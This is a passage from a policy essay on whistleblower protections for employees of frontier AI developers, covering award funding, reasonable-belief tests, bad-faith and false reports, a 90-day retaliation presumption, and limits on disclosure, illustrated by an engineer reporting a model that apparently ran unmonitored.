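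If lawmakers want awards, they could fund them with a fee on frontier developers. Ten $300,000 awards a year would cost $3 million, or $500,000 per company if six companies split it equally. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. Only a few American whistleblower statutes offer substantial awards, as the Institute for Law and AI notes, and none is specific to AI safety. Lawmakers could reasonably start with protection and add awards if few people come forward.

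### Mistakes, bad faith and leaked secrets

Most whistleblower laws protect a mistaken report if the belief behind it was reasonable. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have held in the same circumstances. If the engineer saw nine days of missing logs and had no way of knowing that a second monitor covered the model, the report is mistaken but protected. The test is stricter for people who know more, so someone who had installed the second monitor could not claim the same protection.

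A mistake like this takes an evaluator an hour or two to check against the logs, but it can do a colleague much more harm if the report accuses them of disconnecting the monitor on purpose. ASIC reminds auditors to treat the accused fairly as well as protect the whistleblower. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in audits, which should catch most false alarms before publication.

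Bad faith is a limited problem. Motive does not matter under Australian law or Ganz and Koch's proposal, so an engineer who reports a real gap out of spite towards a manager is protected. This is sensible because the evaluator needs to know about the gap whatever the engineer's motive. Someone who invents a gap is not protected, because they do not reasonably believe it exists.

An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work may file a report, plausible or invented, to make dismissal harder. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider studied this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2020). When participants could get protection just by claiming to believe their report, they made more truthful reports but also more false ones. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Protecting only reports that the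 facts supported reduced these problems.

That result counts against one of Ganz and Koch's recommendations, a presumption, modelled on a California law, that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The presumption would help honest employees but also give failing ones a reason to file a report every three months to stay protected. But requiring employees to prove their reports would be worse in AI companies, where the logs that could prove an engineer right belong to the employer. Lawmakers could keep the reasonable belief test and let employers rebut the presumption with evidence of poor work that predates the report.

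A reasonable belief test does not prevent leaks, because a true and well-founded report can still reveal too much. Other rules have to limit what is revealed, chiefly rules about who may receive a report. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting disclosures to the public in the United States, even in an emergency, because no American law has done so. The law could also protect only as much disclosure as the report needs, as the EU does. To show that a model ran unmonitored, the engineer needs to reveal its internal name, nine dates and where the logs are, all of which would be of very little use to a competitor.
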